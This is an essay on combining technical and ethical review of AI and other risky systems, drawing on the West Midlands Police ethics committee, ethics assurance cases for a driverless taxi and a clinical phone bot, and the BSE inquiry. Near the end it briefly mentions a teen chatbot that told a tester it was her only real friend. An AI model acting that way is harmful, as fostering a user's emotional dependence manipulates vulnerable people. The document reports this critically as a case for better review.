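
West Midlands Police build their own software for tasks such as predicting who will commit serious crimes. In 2019 the region's police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, set up a committee to review these projects during development. Its members include lawyers, computer scientists, ethicists, police officers and lay people. They can advise the force to approve a project, change it or reject it, but the chief constable decides.

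*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on the committee's papers and interviews with 26 people, including members, police staff and community representatives. Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, which is a reason to be cautious about the favourable findings, though the study also contains plenty of criticism.

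The committee asked whether any of the data in a model for predicting serious reoffending could act as a substitute for ethnicity. The force's data scientists tested this and concluded that none could. The committee also objected to using stop-and-search records, and the developers removed searches in which officers had found nothing. Stop-and-search records partly reflect whom the police choose to stop, so they can make a group look more dangerous simply because officers search its members more often.

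The committee also reviewed a national project that tried to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers reported that its predictions were 54% accurate, and the committee repeatedly told them that this was not good enough. The developers then found an error in the code and learned that the true figure was much lower. They shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections. The committee had recognised that even the reported figure was too low to justify police attention to someone who might never commit a crime, though it had not found the error.

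Having both kinds of expertise on one committee did not guarantee that it would notice every important number. When the force evaluated its reoffending model in 2022, the model's accuracy was 92%, but its precision, the share of flagged people who went on to serious offending, had fallen to 38%. The published figures imply that out of 1,000 offenders, about 54 would go on to serious offending, and that the model would correctly flag 41 of them and wrongly flag 66 other people. A model that flagged nobody would have been about 95% accurate. The minutes record no comment from the committee on the fall in precision, although they are not a full transcript. A later version of the model had much better precision.

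Technical language was a persistent difficulty. After the committee recruited more statisticians and data scientists, one member said they no longer needed to understand some of the technical material. Relying on specialists in this way is sensible, but it can recreate the split between technical and normative review inside a joint committee.

The committee also struggled to find out how officers would use the software. The data scientists who presented the projects did not control this, and the committee complained in 2021 that it could not judge a model's ethical impact without knowing how it would be used. Projects often did not return for review after the police began using them. Joining technical and normative review still left a gap between review and officers' use of the software.

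The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* covers policing strategies as well as predictive tools and large language models.

### Adding ethics to a safety case

An ethics assurance case extends the safety case to the broader claim that using a system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) defines a use as acceptable if no one it affects could reasonably reject the decision to go ahead. An objection counts as reasonable only if the person making it wants an arrangement that others could accept too, not just their own advantage.

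Their example is an imaginary driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places in an area five miles wide. The developers first list the benefits and remaining risks for each group, then look for changes that would distribute them more fairly. A simplified version might look like this.

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
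| Passengers | Easier, perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy | Privacy guarantees |
| Pedestrians and residents | Cleaner air, safer streets | Injury, filming by the cars' cameras | Public air-quality data, with a review if quality falls too far |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | Retraining or other jobs |

Nobody may bear risks without getting any benefit. The taxi drivers would, so the argument fails until someone compensates them. If no change can fix this, the service should not go ahead. The developers must also check that the taxis do not restrict people's control over their own lives too much. For instance, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the car to stop for a drunken stag party. The next question is whether the service would entrench inequality, perhaps because disabled people could not use it. Finally, experts and representatives of each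 group discuss the whole arrangement until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise.

Technical evidence matters to both safety cases and ethics assurance cases. If a trial showed that the taxis reduced injuries overall but increased them among wheelchair users, a safety case based on the total might still succeed. An ethics assurance case would have to include a reason why the wheelchair users should accept the service.

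The method gives people a place to argue about values, but it does not settle how much retraining is enough. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much psychological harm or loss of privacy is tolerable. The ethical claim also risks becoming a compliance question again. The central claim in *E-LENS* (2025) is that a model meets "defined ethical requirements", so the argument can be no better than those requirements. *Fair by design* (2024) describes free software for building such ethical arguments. The software may make them easier to inspect, but not necessarily more persuasive.

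Porter and several colleagues did apply their version to a real product in *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023). The product, Dora, is an automated telephone system that talks to patients after cataract surgery and other treatments and identifies those who need a human clinician. Over four workshops, the team unexpectedly found risks to the clinicians, particularly to their autonomy. An existing study that compared Dora's recommendations with an eye specialist's could not have revealed these risks.

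The results were interim, and the workshop participants were the paper's own authors, three of whom worked for Dora's developer. Dora was already in routine use, so its release did not depend on the exercise. The exercise is evidence that the method can prompt a new question, but not that it leads to safer products or better decisions than an ordinary safety case followed by an ethics review.

### What went wrong with BSE advice

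From the 1980s, British cattle suffered an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), which destroys the brain. The government insisted for years that beef was safe to eat. In March 1996 it announced that the disease had probably spread to people as variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, which is fatal. Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the BSE Inquiry (2000) into the official response.

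The government had relied heavily on committees of scientists. The first, in 1988, had four members, none of whom had active research experience of this family of diseases, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*. In 1990 ministers set up the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC). Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reports the inquiry's finding that SEAC ended up giving policy advice on "almost every decision" the government faced over BSE, which its members had not expected and to some extent had not wanted.

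A misunderstanding about spinal cords shows how this could go wrong. An infected animal's spinal cord could contaminate meat. SEAC's members had watched a slaughterhouse demonstration and believed that workers could easily remove the cord cleanly, so they advised that no further action was necessary. Officials at the agriculture ministry knew that some contamination was occurring and took the advice to mean that the scientists were not concerned about it.

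SEAC had given the officials a policy conclusion without the factual belief behind it. If it had written "we assume that slaughterhouses remove the whole cord", the officials could have corrected the assumption. By the counterfactual test, mixing the two kinds of advice probably contributed to this mistake. But SEAC gave its combined advice with only half of the facts. A single reviewer with all the evidence would have known about the contamination and also avoided the mistake.

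The mixture also made it harder to tell who was responsible for policy. In a parliamentary debate on the inquiry, one speaker said ministers and officials had tended to rely too much on scientific committees for policy advice (Hansard, 2001). *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, a journal commentary, accused the government of manipulating SEAC. When a minister follows a committee's advice, the minister and the scientists can each say the other made the decision.

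Confused advice was one of several causes of the disaster. According to Driver (2000), in *BSE*, Phillips thought the biggest factor in the spread of BSE was ignorance of how little infected material an animal had to eat to catch it. Feed companies also deliberately broke a ban on cattle offal in cattle feed. According to a Health Foundation summary, the inquiry concluded that the government had not lied to the public, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake.

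Just Food notes that Britain set up the Food Standards Agency in response to the crisis. The agency opened in April 2000, before Phillips reported. It took over food safety from the ministry that also looked after farming, but it did not separate technical from normative review, because it both assesses risks and advises on policy. The European Union went further in 2002 by creating the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses risks and leaves decisions to the European Commission and national governments. The Red Book committee would probably have preferred the British arrangement, as long as the agency clearly labelled its policy choices.

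### The costs of joint review

Joint review can be slow. The West Midlands committee meets every three months, so a request for more information can easily delay a project by that long. One police interviewee complained that finished software went unused while staff waited for permission from a committee that had no power to grant it. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*, a summary of the same research, says that the committee did not impede operational policing. Adding more committees could cause further delay. One writer, in comments published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020), feared that consulting other committees late would produce too many conflicting opinions for a project to progress. The Stanford team has suggested that a funder might save time by adding one or two ethics reviewers to an existing scientific panel.

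Reviewers also make mistakes outside their own fields. Stanford's panel asked one team how it would share its sea-level findings with Indigenous communities living near ice sheets. The researchers replied that sea level did not change more for communities closer to the ice, and the panel dropped the question. The mistake did little harm because the panel was willing to listen. A less humble joint committee with a veto could have delayed the grant over a misunderstanding of physics.

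A broad remit leads to disputes about where it ends. Some police staff thought the West Midlands committee strayed into operational decisions that belonged to the chief constable. For example, they had asked about a particular model involving drones and ended up discussing whether the police should use drones at all. This is much the same complaint as "ethics creep". The committee had good reason to ask, since whether a model is acceptable depends on what officers do with it, but that did not give it the authority to decide.

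Political pressure is harder to measure. When the same people estimate a risk and recommend what to do about it, anyone who dislikes the likely recommendation has a reason to press them to change the estimate. The reviewers may also skew the estimate themselves without noticing. The Stanford panel has some protection because its members do not work on the projects and the first round of comments is anonymous.

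A joint panel's accountability may be weak even if nobody pressures it. One Stanford researcher said that an institutional review board would face serious consequences if it approved too many harmful experiments, while the new panel seemed to face none, and so questioned how much authority the panel should have over funding. A joint panel, like separate reviewers, needs someone who must answer for its decisions.

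### Smaller repairs

Organisations can get some of the benefits of joint review while keeping two sets of reviewers. Giving one person responsibility for questions that nobody else covers has the most direct experimental support, because teams of AI agents with a named safety lead caught many more sepsis cases than ordinary teams. The lead could change any part of the software, so the experiment supports naming an owner who has the power to make changes. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large in human teams. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. Early tests found the framework usable and good at identifying problems specific to a system, but they did not test the chart separately from the interviews, scoring scheme and report template. In the teen chatbot case, a named owner of "effects on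 users that no test covers" would at least have been an obvious person to receive the tester's comment that the chatbot had called itself her only real friend.

The case for sharing evidence is strong, although it rests on accidents and case studies. SEAC needed to know what happened in slaughterhouses, and the FAA needed to know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. In both cases somebody already had the information, so sharing it would have taken much less work than setting up a new committee. But reviewers also have to understand the evidence they receive. The West Midlands committee might have paid more attention to "62 of every 100 people flagged will not go on to serious crime" than to a precision of 0.38 in a table.

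There is little good evidence that requiring people to report concerns outside their remit keeps findings from being lost, though it seems like the simplest solution. In the experiment with AI agents, telling coders to report concerns to their manager did not reliably help. Technical reviewers at NeurIPS are already supposed to flag ethical problems, but they do so inconsistently. Reporting is also useless if the recipient can ignore it. OpenAI has promised to let testers' impressions block a launch, which addresses this problem, but outsiders cannot yet tell how well it works.

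No study described here tests whether requiring written reasons for rejecting advice changes decisions. Meta must respond publicly to its Oversight Board's recommendations but can still reject them. Requiring reasons would still have helped in the West Midlands, where no public document systematically records whether the police followed the committee's advice. Reviewers should give reasons too. The force's data scientists said the committee's recommendations sometimes lacked explanations, and on rare occasions they misread a concern because the minutes left out a nuance.

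Writing down reasons takes little time and would make later inquiries much easier. If the chatbot's launch manager had to write two sentences explaining why the tester's comment did not matter, an investigator could tell whether the manager had understood the warning and overruled it or had never really considered it.
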